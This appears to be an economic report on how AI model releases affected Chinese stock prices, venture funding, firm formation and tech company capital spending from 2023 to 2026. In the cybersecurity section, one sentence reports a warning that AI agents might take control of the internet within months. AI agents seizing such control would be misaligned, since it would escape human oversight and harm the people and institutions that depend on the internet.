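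A-share investors reward some AI announcements much more than others. In an undergraduate thesis at NYU Shanghai, *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market*, Chen (2026) studied 104 announcements by A-share companies that they were adopting or developing AI, made between February and August 2025. From the day of the announcement to five trading days later, the average cumulative abnormal return was 4.4%, but the median was only 0.5% because a few large winners produced most of the average gain. After 20 days the average had fallen to 2.3% and was no longer statistically significant. Companies offering AI products or services to customers did better than those using AI internally. Because these were the companies' own announcements, mostly made after DeepSeek R1, the results show how investors price AI news in general, not how they respond to a foreign release.

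*Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (2025) examined 152 A-share companies in the AI industry and found that the launch brought a significant short-term gain in their share prices, followed by a longer adjustment. Share prices were more volatile for upstream companies, which supply the industry's inputs, because an efficient model might reduce demand for what they sell.

Some of the stock market gain from R1 probably reflected real use of the model. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao 2025, preliminary draft) found that American companies likely to use generative AI gained 1.2% relative to others in the six trading days to 28 January 2025, while AI developers and their hardware suppliers had abnormal returns of −4.6%. The effect on likely users was larger in China, where ChatGPT had never been available. Zhao also asked Chinese listed companies about their plans. Of the 925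 that answered, 23% had already deployed DeepSeek and another 32% planned to.

The broadest study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), offers little evidence that Chinese shares follow the global AI business closely. It ranked companies by how closely their share prices tracked worldwide use of AI models. In the five days around releases by the leading laboratories, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%, or 0.9% after further adjustments. Across all weeks, with or without releases, the most exposed companies also had higher returns in developed markets, but in emerging markets, including China, the difference was half as large and not statistically significant. Because that result pools China with other countries, it does not rule out a strong Chinese reaction to particular models.

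### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese releases moved share prices around the world and show how markets react to a domestic shock. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares prices over 24–27 January 2025 for R1 and 15–17 July 2026 for K3. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, chose the January dates because investors took several days to react to R1, which DeepSeek had published on 20 January. They reacted to K3 almost immediately.

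| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
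| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost value. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed, so they sold Nvidia shares. But demand grew, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the following year.

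Investors learned nothing similar about costs from K3. It performed close to the best American models and was priced accordingly, at $15 per million output tokens. Running the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Taboga's interpretation, investors learned that there was one more credible supplier of near-frontier models. This was worst for companies that sold such models and little else. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 was released. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models, but they can make money from AI through their other businesses and millions of existing customers.

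The figures are plain price changes, with no adjustment for α, β or the market, and Taboga warns that they do not estimate what either model caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip shares while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Such events could have enlarged the falls or hidden part of them, so the effect of the releases could be smaller or larger than the figures.

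General bad news still cannot explain much of Zhipu's 35% fall, because world shares lost less than 2%. The timing also points to K3. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) reports that Zhipu fell 28.5% and MiniMax 15.6% on 17 July alone, the day after the launch. Zhipu had risen almost 1,300% that year, so it had plenty of room to fall, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El multimillonario chino de la IA, Yan Junjie, lucha contra una fuerte*, a Spanish version of a Forbes article. Early investors in MiniMax had also just become free to sell their shares.

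ChatGPT lifted Chinese AI shares in 2023, and R1, a Chinese model, later lifted them too. Both raised hopes for companies that might imitate, supply or use the new technology, and almost every listed Chinese AI company was then in one of those groups. K3, also a Chinese model, drove down the shares of two Chinese AI companies in 2026 because it drew customers' attention away from companies that already had models to sell. A foreign model could do the same, though access restrictions would reduce the effect inside China.

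### Model developers after Mythos Preview and Fable 5

No study appears to have isolated the effect on Chinese shares of Mythos Preview, Fable 5 or the American releases of November 2026. The only evidence is price reports from around those dates, and Zhipu's shares are so volatile that a one-day move is weak evidence of a reaction. 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股震荡下挫，智谱、MINIMAX-W均跌超10%* (2026) and its related headlines report falls of more than 7% on 19 March, 8% on 15 April, and 10% on both 5 June and 26 June. Anthropic announced neither Mythos Preview nor Fable 5 on any of those days.

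The fall on 5 June came four days before Fable 5 was released. By that morning, Zhipu's shares were already 34% below their high and MiniMax's more than 50% below theirs, according to 鞭牛士's *双双大跌！智谱市值跌破6000亿港元、MiniMax跌破2000亿港元* (2026). Anyone who compared May prices with mid-June prices could easily blame Fable 5 for losses that came before it.

Zhipu's shares then recovered and reached a new record later in June, more than 50% above their 5 June level. Fable 5 evidently did not convince investors that Zhipu could no longer compete. It is impossible to say whether Fable 5 helped or hurt the shares, because Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a week later and new restrictions on access to American models that month improved Chinese suppliers' prospects. Five weeks after Fable 5, the shares lost a third of their value around the launch of K3. A strong new Chinese competitor looks much more damaging to Zhipu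 than a stronger American one.

American companies did more harm through their prices. In August, Zhipu's shares fell by almost 17% in a morning, days after it had released GLM-5.3. 第一财经's *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌* (2026) attributed the fall partly to investors' disappointment that the model wasn't larger. It also cited OpenAI's price cut of about 80% on one model and Anthropic's decision to price Claude Opus 5 at half as much as Fable 5. These lower prices threatened Chinese developers' main advantage, which was being the cheap alternative. Investors had also paid a premium for Zhipu and MiniMax because no other Chinese model developers were listed, and several competitors were now preparing to list.

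Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* reported that by October, Zhipu and MiniMax had lost a combined $150 billion in market value from their highs, with Zhipu down 81%. Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, struggled to see where they could go "between US models being better, and DeepSeek being most efficient". Chinese regulatory news had also hurt the shares. In September, Zhipu fell by as much as 7.4% and MiniMax by 6.3% on news that regulators were investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*.

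### Security companies and the threat of AI hacking

Mythos Preview was a more direct shock to cybersecurity companies. In the United States, investors initially feared that a model so good at finding flaws would make existing security products obsolete. Palo Alto Networks shares fell about 12% in three trading days in April, and Akamai shares fell 20%, according to Zonebourse's *Claude Mythos d'Anthropic fait plonger les acteurs de la cybersécurité* (2026).

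Chinese cybersecurity shares were weak in early 2026 because of fears about AI agents. 格隆汇's *集体涨停，美股送来大礼包？* (2026) argues that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to selected organisations gradually changed investors' minds, because companies would have to spend more on defence if AI made attacks easier. On 15 September, several Chinese cybersecurity shares rose by their daily limit after an American fund of cybersecurity companies had its best day ever. The immediate cause was an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that AI agents might be able to take control of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

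But many of these Chinese shares had also hit their limits on 14 September, before the American rally. China's national cybersecurity week opened that day, and on 11 September the industry ministry had published a plan for AI and software that called for better security. The rise may therefore have begun with expectations of state support and continued on news from America. Speculation also played a part. Sinovatio, which reached its limit four days in a row, earned at most 2% of its revenue from AI products and was losing money.

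A foreign release set off the next surge more directly. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber, a model built for cybersecurity, on 2 December Beijing time. That morning, four Chinese cybersecurity shares rose by 20% and nine others by 10%, according to 金融界's *网络安全涨停潮！板块内超10股涨停* (2026). The article attributed the gains to both the release and a series of recent cyberattacks around the world.

Chinese security shares jumped again on 4 December, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption. As in 2023, Chinese companies tried to calm investors. Reuters' *Chinese cybersecurity stocks surge amid growing fears about data security* reports that Jilin University Zhengyuan Information Technologies rose 10% despite saying it had earned nothing from post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. This time, however, established American companies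 had made similar gains. 金融界's *概念突然爆火！涨停扎堆* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike had each risen at least 13% overnight. Much of the Chinese rise therefore probably reflected a worldwide bet on security spending rather than a new judgement about China's position in AI.

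## Venture funding and the founding of new companies

The share rally of early 2023 did not directly help entrepreneurs who wanted to build a Chinese ChatGPT, because their companies were too young to be listed. They needed venture capital, which was becoming scarce. The accounting firm KPMG counted $7.4 billion of venture investment in China in the first quarter of 2023, down from $15.1 billion a year earlier, according to Pension Policy International's *ChatGPT spurs interest of pensions and institutional investors in Chinese AI firms*.

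Venture investment fell 51% in China, compared with 55% in the United States and 60% globally, so the main cause was probably worldwide. Irene Chu, a partner at KPMG China, said investors were cautious because there were few public listings, which are one of the main ways venture investors get their money back.

### Total funding, AI funding and the number of deals

Total funding can fall during an AI boom. AI companies can take a larger share of the smaller total, and investors can make many small AI deals. KPMG's report for early 2023 did not separate AI from other industries, but the research firm Preqin did. According to Preqin figures in a Bloomberg article carried by Stars and Stripes in June 2023, AI investment in the year to mid-June came to $4 billion in China and $26.6 billion in the United States. The gap in the number of AI venture deals was smaller. The United States had about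 447, and China had more than two-thirds as many.

Two-thirds of 447 is about 300, so the average Chinese deal was worth roughly $13 million and the average American one $60 million. A few very large investments may have inflated the American average. Microsoft had agreed in January to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, according to KrASIA's *ChatGPT rush kicks US-China AI race into higher gear*, and Preqin may have counted some or all of it.

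These figures show only that China gained on the United States in the number of AI deals. They don't prove that ChatGPT multiplied the number of Chinese deals, as people sometimes claim. China had made about half as many AI deals as the United States over the previous two years, and that ratio would also have risen if American investors had made fewer deals. AI had already overtaken consumer technology in Chinese venture deals in 2022, so at least part of the move towards AI came before ChatGPT.

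The excitement of 2023 did not lead to a lasting increase in funding for new AI companies. PitchBook (2026), a data firm, found that Chinese AI companies raised $10.4 billion in early-stage deals in 2021 but only $3.3 billion in 2025. Growth-stage deals, for companies that had already proved themselves, rose to $2.6 billion in 2025.

Total funding also differs between databases. For the first quarter of 2025, the data firm Dealroom counted $6.9 billion for Chinese start-ups, while KPMG counted $11.4 billion. KPMG uses PitchBook's data, which include investments by ordinary companies and rounds that are partly debt, but exclude most rounds in which a private equity firm is the only investor. Because comparisons over time need a single series, the figures below are all KPMG's. Those from late 2024 to mid-2026 come from KPMG (2026), and the latest is from 聯合新聞網's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源*.

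| Quarter | Venture investment in China | AI events in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | $15.1 billion | |
| Q1 2023 | $7.4 billion | First full quarter after ChatGPT |
| Q3 2024 | $12.3 billion | OpenAI previews o1 |
| Q4 2024 | $18.4 billion | |
| Q1 2025 | $11.4 billion | DeepSeek R1 |
| Q2 2025 | $10.5 billion | |
| Q3 2025 | $15.1 billion | |
| Q4 2025 | $17.1 billion | |
| Q1 2026 | $22.5 billion | Zhipu and MiniMax list in Hong Kong |
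| Q2 2026 | $35.1 billion | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek's first funding round |
| Q3 2026 | $27.2 billion | Kimi K3 |

Figures for recent quarters are provisional. KPMG first estimated investment in Asia at $50.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and later lowered its estimate to $44.6 billion, so the figure for China that quarter may also be too high.

### The founders of 2023 and their backers

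The best evidence that ChatGPT drew people into the industry comes from founders and investors. Wang Xiaochuan, who had sold the search engine Sogou to Tencent, told Bloomberg that everyone had heard "the sound of the starter pistol". By April 2023 Wang had set up Baichuan and raised $50 million, and by June the company had released an open-weight model. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, raised $230 million for a new rival to OpenAI, in one of the ten largest venture deals in the Asia-Pacific region that quarter. Wang Changhu, a former head of ByteDance's AI laboratory, said dozens of investors had got in touch on WeChat in a single day. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, estimated that as many as 50 Chinese firms were working on large language models.

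Some investors doubted that this would last. Grant Pan, the finance chief of the wealth manager Noah Holdings, said investors were "chasing the concept" before anyone knew its commercial use. Wayne Shiong of China Growth Capital was more hopeful and said China had been "handed this assignment by the other side". His remark suggests why a foreign release might lead to more investment. Tiffany Hsiao, a fund manager at Artisan Partners, recalled that in 2019 Chinese companies had put less emphasis on generative AI because it was expensive to train and unproven. ChatGPT showed that the technology worked, but training it was still expensive.

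The expense helps explain why Alibaba and Tencent became so important. Both invested in Moonshot, alongside venture firms such as HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) and IDG Capital. Tencent later put about 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The total, about $3 billion, is three-quarters of Preqin's 2023 figure for all Chinese AI investment.

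A venture fund has to sell its stakes within a set period and return the money to its own investors, which is difficult when few companies can list. Alibaba and Tencent can wait, because they invest from their own revenue. They can also benefit from a model company without selling its shares, since Alibaba can sell it cloud computing and Tencent can use its models in WeChat. Both also develop their own models, so their investments protect them if a start-up's model is better. In DeepSeek's second round, most industrial investors wanted future cooperation on technology and business uses, while financial investors cared more about the valuation and their expected returns, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

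### Did ChatGPT lead more people to start companies?

Most new businesses never raise venture capital, so these figures exclude them. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly all new businesses, using official records of 12.8 million firms registered in China from January 2021 to December 2024. It tests whether ChatGPT increased the number of new firms in places where people already knew about AI.

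Cai and colleagues divided China into 166,156 hexagonal cells of about 5 square kilometres and assigned each new firm to a cell by its registered address. They did the same with 340,771 AI patents from 2010 to 2019. They treated the 10,183 cells (6.1%) with at least one of these patents, called AI cells here, as the places with AI expertise.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in new firms after ChatGPT in AI cells with the change in other cells. Comparing only the number of firms in each would be misleading because AI cells are mostly in large cities, where people start more businesses anyway. Looking only at the change in AI cells would also be misleading, because much else changed in China at the end of 2022. Suppose an AI cell goes from 20 new firms a quarter to 24, while another cell in the same city goes from 5 to 6. The changes are 4 and 1, so the estimated effect is 3 firms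 a quarter. The method assumes that without ChatGPT both cells would have changed by the same number.

Cai and colleagues made this comparison for all the cells at once with an equation that amounts to:

new firms = β × (1 for an AI cell after ChatGPT, otherwise 0) + the cell's usual level for that season + the city's level in that quarter + error

The quantity of interest is β, the number of extra firms per AI cell per quarter. The second term removes seasonal patterns, such as the Lunar New Year lull, and lasting differences between cells. The third removes anything that affected every cell in a city equally, such as a citywide subsidy.

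They estimated β at 5.038, or about five extra firms per AI cell and quarter. Before ChatGPT, the AI cells had shown no sign of pulling away from the others. To get a national figure, Cai and colleagues multiplied β by the number of AI cells and by eight quarters, then divided by the 6.87 million firms registered after ChatGPT:

5.038 × 10,183 ≈ 51,300 firms a quarter

51,300 × 8 ≈ 410,000 firms

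410,000 ÷ 6.87 million ≈ 6.0%

The multiplication is right, but the number of quarters is inconsistent. The equation counts the last quarter of 2022 as "after ChatGPT", although OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so there are nine quarters up to the end of 2024. With nine, the total would be about 462,000 firms, or 6.7%.

Uncertainty about β matters more than the extra quarter. The standard error of β is 1.395, which gives a 95% range of about 2.3 to 7.8 firms, or roughly 3% to 9% of national entry. A few cells with very high firm entry also raise the estimate. When Cai and colleagues limited the most extreme values across the whole sample, β fell to 2.5, which would reduce the national share to 3.0%.

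All of the increase came from small firms, those with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $150,000). AI cells gained 7.7 small firms per quarter and lost 3.1 larger ones. New firms in AI cells also had slightly fewer shareholders and executives, and a slightly larger share had first-time founders. Cai and colleagues conclude that generative AI does some of the work of a co-founder, so people can start a business with less money and fewer partners.

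Only 0.8 of the five extra firms per cell were in the business of developing AI or supplying its data and hardware. Most of the others were businesses that might use AI, especially shops and business service firms. A foreign release could therefore encourage thousands of people to start firms without noticeably increasing venture funding.

### Reopening, Chinese chatbots and the national total

The end of zero-COVID is the most obvious competing explanation for the new firms, since it came one week after ChatGPT's release. Retail had the largest increase in new firms of any industry, and catering and entertainment also gained. Lockdowns had hurt these businesses, and there is no obvious reason ChatGPT would help someone open a restaurant more than a factory.

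Comparing cells within the same city removes some of the effect of reopening, but probably not all. In the example above, the AI cell and its neighbour both grew by 20%. Even if reopening had caused all of that growth, the estimate would still have been three extra firms due to ChatGPT, because the method compares numbers of firms rather than percentages. The AI cells are mostly in busy city districts, so a general recovery could easily produce a result like this.

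Cai and colleagues ran several tests that partly answer this objection. Cells with unusually many non-AI patents showed almost no increase after ChatGPT. Cells that had unusually many new firms before 2019, given their AI patents, gained only 1.2 small firms, compared with 7.7 in AI cells. But that second group included half of all cells, and because the average cell in the study had fewer than five new firms a quarter, the group cannot have averaged more than about ten. That is far fewer than in the AI cells, so the group would have gained fewer firms even if every cell had grown by the same percentage. Comparing percentage growth would be a better test.

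Two other checks make chance and regional differences unlikely explanations. When Cai and colleagues assigned the AI label to cells at random 100 times, the average effect was close to zero. When they compared each AI cell with its five nearest cells without AI patents, the effect was still 4.3 firms. They argue that the second result also rules out government support for AI as the cause. That is less convincing, because cities often concentrate support in particular technology parks, so a park with many AI patents could have received subsidies that neighboring cells did not.

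Cai and colleagues note that some Chinese developers and professionals gained access to ChatGPT within weeks of its release, but a shopkeeper in 2024 was more likely to use a Chinese chatbot from a company such as Baidu or Alibaba. Their estimate therefore covers generative AI as a whole. The share attributable to ChatGPT's release depends on how much later the Chinese chatbots would have arrived without it, which the registration data cannot show.

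The national figure of 6.0% also depends on the assumption that ChatGPT had no effect outside the AI cells. If it led people to start firms outside those cells too, the true total is higher. If some founders registered in an AI district when they would otherwise have registered elsewhere in the city, the true total is lower, because the method counts both the gain in one cell and the loss in the other toward the effect.

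National registrations offer a rough check on the 6.0% estimate. Cai and colleagues count 5.95 million new firms before ChatGPT and 6.87 million after it. If they divided the data at the end of November 2022, the average rose from about 259,000 firms a month to 275,000, or 6%. For the estimate to be right, ChatGPT would have to explain the entire increase, with no net effect from the end of lockdowns and the weak economy. Those two could have cancelled out, but the estimate looks high. The study gives good evidence that new small firms became more concentrated in places with AI expertise, but much weaker evidence that a foreign release created 410,000 of them.

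### The retreat of American investors

While people in China were founding more small firms, foreign investors were leaving. Chinese AI companies raised $110 billion between 2015 and 2021, of which $40.2 billion came from deals that included American investors, often alongside others, according to a Georgetown University study cited by Pension Policy International. Americans provided over 20% of all Chinese start-up funding in 2017 and 2018. By the first quarter of 2025, their share was below 2%, according to Dealroom figures in China Innovation Watch.

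The US government made this retreat partly compulsory. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing and AI. The Treasury's rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, bans Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and requires them to report investments in companies developing some smaller models. The rule as issued exempted publicly traded shares, so Americans can legally invest in some of these companies once they are listed.

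The rule took effect less than three weeks before DeepSeek released R1, but it can't explain much of the fall in Chinese venture funding that followed. Dealroom's total for the first quarter of 2025 was 45% lower than a year earlier. Even if Americans had still been providing 20% of the money and had all left at once, their departure would account for less than half of the drop. Most of them had probably left before the rule took effect, because relations between the two countries had been getting worse for years.

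China also made foreign investment harder. Many Chinese start-ups have used offshore holding companies to take foreign money. Moonshot had to replace its offshore holding company with a mainland one before regulators would approve a listing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. Dünya's *Özel sermaye devleri Çin’de frene bastı* reports that ten of the world's largest private equity firms announced no new investments in mainland China in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 12 in 2021. The reasons it gives include regulatory uncertainty, the difficulty of selling existing stakes and closer Chinese scrutiny of foreign money in fields such as AI.

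Chinese model companies therefore became more dependent on Chinese money. This weakened one possible effect of foreign releases, because an American investor impressed by Claude Mythos could no longer easily respond by backing a Chinese competitor.

### DeepSeek R1 and the fall of early 2025

Chinese venture funding fell despite the release of R1. From January to April 2025, its value was about 50% lower than a year earlier and the number of deals was about 16% lower, according to GlobalData figures in Crowdfund Insider's *China VC Funding Reportedly Declines by Around 50% YoY During Jan-April 2025*. Most of the decline in value therefore came from a drop in the average deal size. KPMG's venture funding total for the Asia-Pacific region fell to a record low in the first quarter, even as the new Chinese models excited investors, according to The Asset's *AI drives surge in venture capital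 investment* (2025).

The venture slump began before R1's release. Fortune (2025) reported in early January that venture deals in Asia were 42% below their 2021 peak, and attributed the decline to high interest rates, geopolitical tension and China's weak economy. Investors also could not invest in DeepSeek itself, which did not complete its first funding round until June 2026.

Investors did compete harder for other AI start-ups. Shi Yaqiong, a vice-president at the Beijing fund Jinqiu Capital, told AFP that projects of a kind valued at $10–20 million in 2024 were expected to start at around $20–40 million in 2025. Wu Chenglin's software company DeepWisdom had nearly closed three times, but it raised 220 million yuan (about $30 million) in the year after R1. Wu said DeepSeek had given people in Chinese AI confidence they had lacked, according to SpaceDaily's *Inside China's buzzing AI scene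 year after DeepSeek shock* (2026). These sums were far too small to lift the national total for venture investment. A start-up valued at $40 million that sold 25% of its shares would raise $10 million, and it would take more than 1,000 such deals to match the venture investment of one weak quarter.

### Listings and giant funding rounds in 2026

KPMG's total began to recover in the third quarter of 2025. In January 2026 Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, and their shares rose sharply. The listings gave venture investors evidence that they could eventually sell their stakes in model companies, and a public price to use in valuing the companies that were still private. KPMG described investors as returning cautiously to China that quarter, while Hong Kong's market for new listings improved, particularly for AI companies.

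The big increase came in the second quarter, when investment reached $35.1 billion. KPMG lists deals of $7.4 billion for DeepSeek, $3 billion for ByteDance, $2.5 billion for the model developer StepFun and $2 billion for Moonshot. These four deals made up 42% of the total and exceeded the whole increase over the previous quarter. Across Asia, investment rose by 60% in KPMG's original figures while the number of deals slipped from 2,724 to 2,676, so the growth came from much larger deals.

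KPMG's $7.4 billion figure for DeepSeek seems to include nearly $3 billion of its founder's own money, which is not venture capital in the usual sense. According to 郑, DeepSeek's first round came to about 51 billion yuan, roughly the amount KPMG gives, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, personally provided about 20 billion of it. But even without any of the four large AI deals, Chinese companies raised about $20 billion that quarter, nearly double the total of a year earlier. Batteries, robotics and carmaking also attracted large investments, so AI models were not the only reason for the recovery.

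Moonshot's valuation rose sharply before it released Kimi K3. In early June it was seeking money at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its valuation half a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). It had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion but closed the round at $3.5 billion after K3 came out in July, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The round valued Moonshot at US$35 billion including the new money, or US$31.5 billion without it. K3 may have helped Moonshot raise up to three and a half times what it had sought, but it hardly changed the valuation at which investors bought in.

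By October Moonshot had closed another round at about $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Its valuation had grown more slowly than its annual recurring revenue (yearly sales at the current rate), which rose from $300 million in June to about $1 billion. Investors were paying about 50 times revenue, down from about 100 times in June. That is still very expensive, but the valuation could have risen without investors becoming more optimistic.

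DeepSeek's second round was larger than early reports suggested. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) reported on 6 October that the company was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan. DeepSeek ultimately raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.7 billion), more than KPMG counted for all Chinese venture investment in the first quarter of 2025. The round valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion). The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* gives a valuation of $86 billion only because it assumes a raise of 100 billion yuan, a rounded figure.

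The 31 new partners in the investment vehicle included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned telephone companies, and state money made up more than a fifth of the total. Most of the investors received no voting rights. They also had almost no room to negotiate and saw only limited information about the company, according to 世界新聞網. Investors accept such terms only when they fear missing a deal. DeepSeek still has much less money than its American competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

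### What drove the recovery

The American releases of 2026 came too late to have started the recovery in Chinese venture investment. Quarterly investment more than doubled, from $10.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $22.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Earlier foreign models had helped create demand for Chinese ones, but funding stayed low for two years despite that demand.

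Chinese releases are more clearly linked to particular deals than foreign ones are. Moonshot raised more than its target just after releasing K3. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target of 50 billion yuan after releasing V4.1 Flash in September, and Bloomberg's sources attributed the unexpected demand to the success of its latest model. In both cases the amount investors offered changed within weeks, which makes other explanations less likely. There seems to be no comparable evidence linking Mythos Preview or Fable 5 to a Chinese funding round. However, the Moonshot and DeepSeek deals don't show whether investors would otherwise have put the money into another Chinese company.

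Open listing markets explain the timing of the wider recovery better than any single model does. In 2023, when ChatGPT failed to lift total funding, investors complained about the lack of listings. They returned in large numbers once AI companies could list in Hong Kong. In its report on the third quarter of 2026, KPMG credited successful start-ups with lifting investors' confidence, and also cited an improving economy, official priorities and demand for alternatives in strategically important technologies. Foreign models may have affected funding indirectly through that demand, since Chinese customers need an alternative more when they cannot use a strong American model.

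The stock market alone cannot explain the largest deals, however. By October Zhipu had lost 81% of its peak value, yet that month Moonshot closed its round at $50 billion and DeepSeek raised twice what it had first sought. Private investors evidently thought these two companies would do better than listed ones. Moonshot hopes to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, and DeepSeek may follow in Shanghai later that year, so public investors could soon decide whether those valuations were too high.

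## Spending by large Chinese technology companies

Alibaba and Tencent spend most of their AI money on their own chips, data centres and models, though they also invest in start-ups. Tencent's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than three-quarters of what DeepSeek raised in its second funding round.

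### From ChatGPT to Ernie Bot

A foreign release usually changes what a large company works on before it changes how much the company spends. Managers see that people want a product their company does not yet sell, and they worry that a competitor will offer it first. They move engineers and chips from other projects and launch a rival model. If that model attracts users, the company has to buy more chips to serve them.

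Baidu was the first large Chinese technology company to launch a rival to ChatGPT. It already had the ERNIE language models, but had not turned them into a general-purpose chatbot. On 7 February 2023, the day after Google unveiled its own chatbot, Baidu said it would launch Ernie Bot in March. KrASIA reported that Alibaba, Tencent, the games company NetEase and the retailer JD.com announced similar plans the same week.

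Baidu had little reason to fear ChatGPT, which was not available in China. Citi analyst Alicia Yap pointed out that Baidu also had no domestic rival comparable to Microsoft's Bing, which was about to use OpenAI's technology to compete with Google. The more likely danger was that another Chinese company would copy ChatGPT before Baidu did.

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March, 106 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is too little time to build a data centre, so Baidu had to rely on its existing models and chips. People at Baidu and Tencent told Nikkei Asia that large Chinese companies had stockpiled advanced chips over several years because they feared further American sanctions. Jeffrey Lee, a venture investor at NLVC, thought the companies had enough to start services like ChatGPT, but "probably not at scale". Baidu showed recorded demonstrations at the launch and did not open the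 chatbot to the general public until the end of August. A shortage of chips may have contributed to the delay, though Baidu also needed regulatory approval.

Tencent later made similar reassignments. It reorganised its AI teams in the months around the end of 2024, and in late 2025 it was keeping scarce AI chips for its own products instead of renting them to cloud customers. Capital expenditure does not include these changes, so it omits the earliest part of a company's response.

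Baidu's main business has shrunk even though the company launched first. Baidu (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue from online marketing fell 22% from a year earlier, to 11.9 billion yuan. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94%, but only to 8.2 billion yuan. Baidu's operations generated 2.8 billion yuan of cash that quarter, which leaves it much less to invest than Alibaba or Tencent.

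Baidu was soon one of perhaps 50 Chinese firms building large language models. Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research, had warned in February 2023 that only bigger companies could afford the data needed for training. The number of serious competitors did shrink. By the summer of 2026, the strongest Chinese language models came from Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, while DeepSeek offered the lowest prices. New competitors still appeared, but they included established companies that could pay for models with money from their other businesses, such as the phone maker Xiaomi.

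### Capital expenditure since ChatGPT

The table gives annual capital expenditure in billions of dollars. Tencent's first two figures come from RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates* (2025). 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026) reports the combined totals, which are SemiAnalysis estimates. ByteDance is not publicly listed, so its figures come from people familiar with its plans.

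| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 3.4 | 10.7 | 11.5 | About 25 by September |
| Alibaba | | | About 17 (AI and cloud only, year to September) | About 22 by September |
| ByteDance | | | Less than 35 | Up to 70 (under consideration) |
| These three and Baidu | | About 35 | More than 50 | About 100 (forecast) |

Tencent's capital expenditure did not surge until 2024, when it tripled, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Quarterly figures, in billions of yuan, allow a closer comparison with particular model releases. Alibaba's figures come from KrASIA and, for the latest quarter, 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Tencent's 2026 figures come from Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026).

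| Quarter | Alibaba | Tencent | Selected releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | | 17.1 | OpenAI o1 (preview) |
| Q4 2024 | | 36.6 | DeepSeek V3 |
| Q1 2025 | | 27.5 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Q2 2025 | 38.7 | 19.1 | OpenAI o3 |
| Q3 2025 | 31.5 | 13.0 | GPT-5 |
| Q4 2025 | 29.0 | 19.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 26.9 | 31.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 67.7 | 52.8 | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 |
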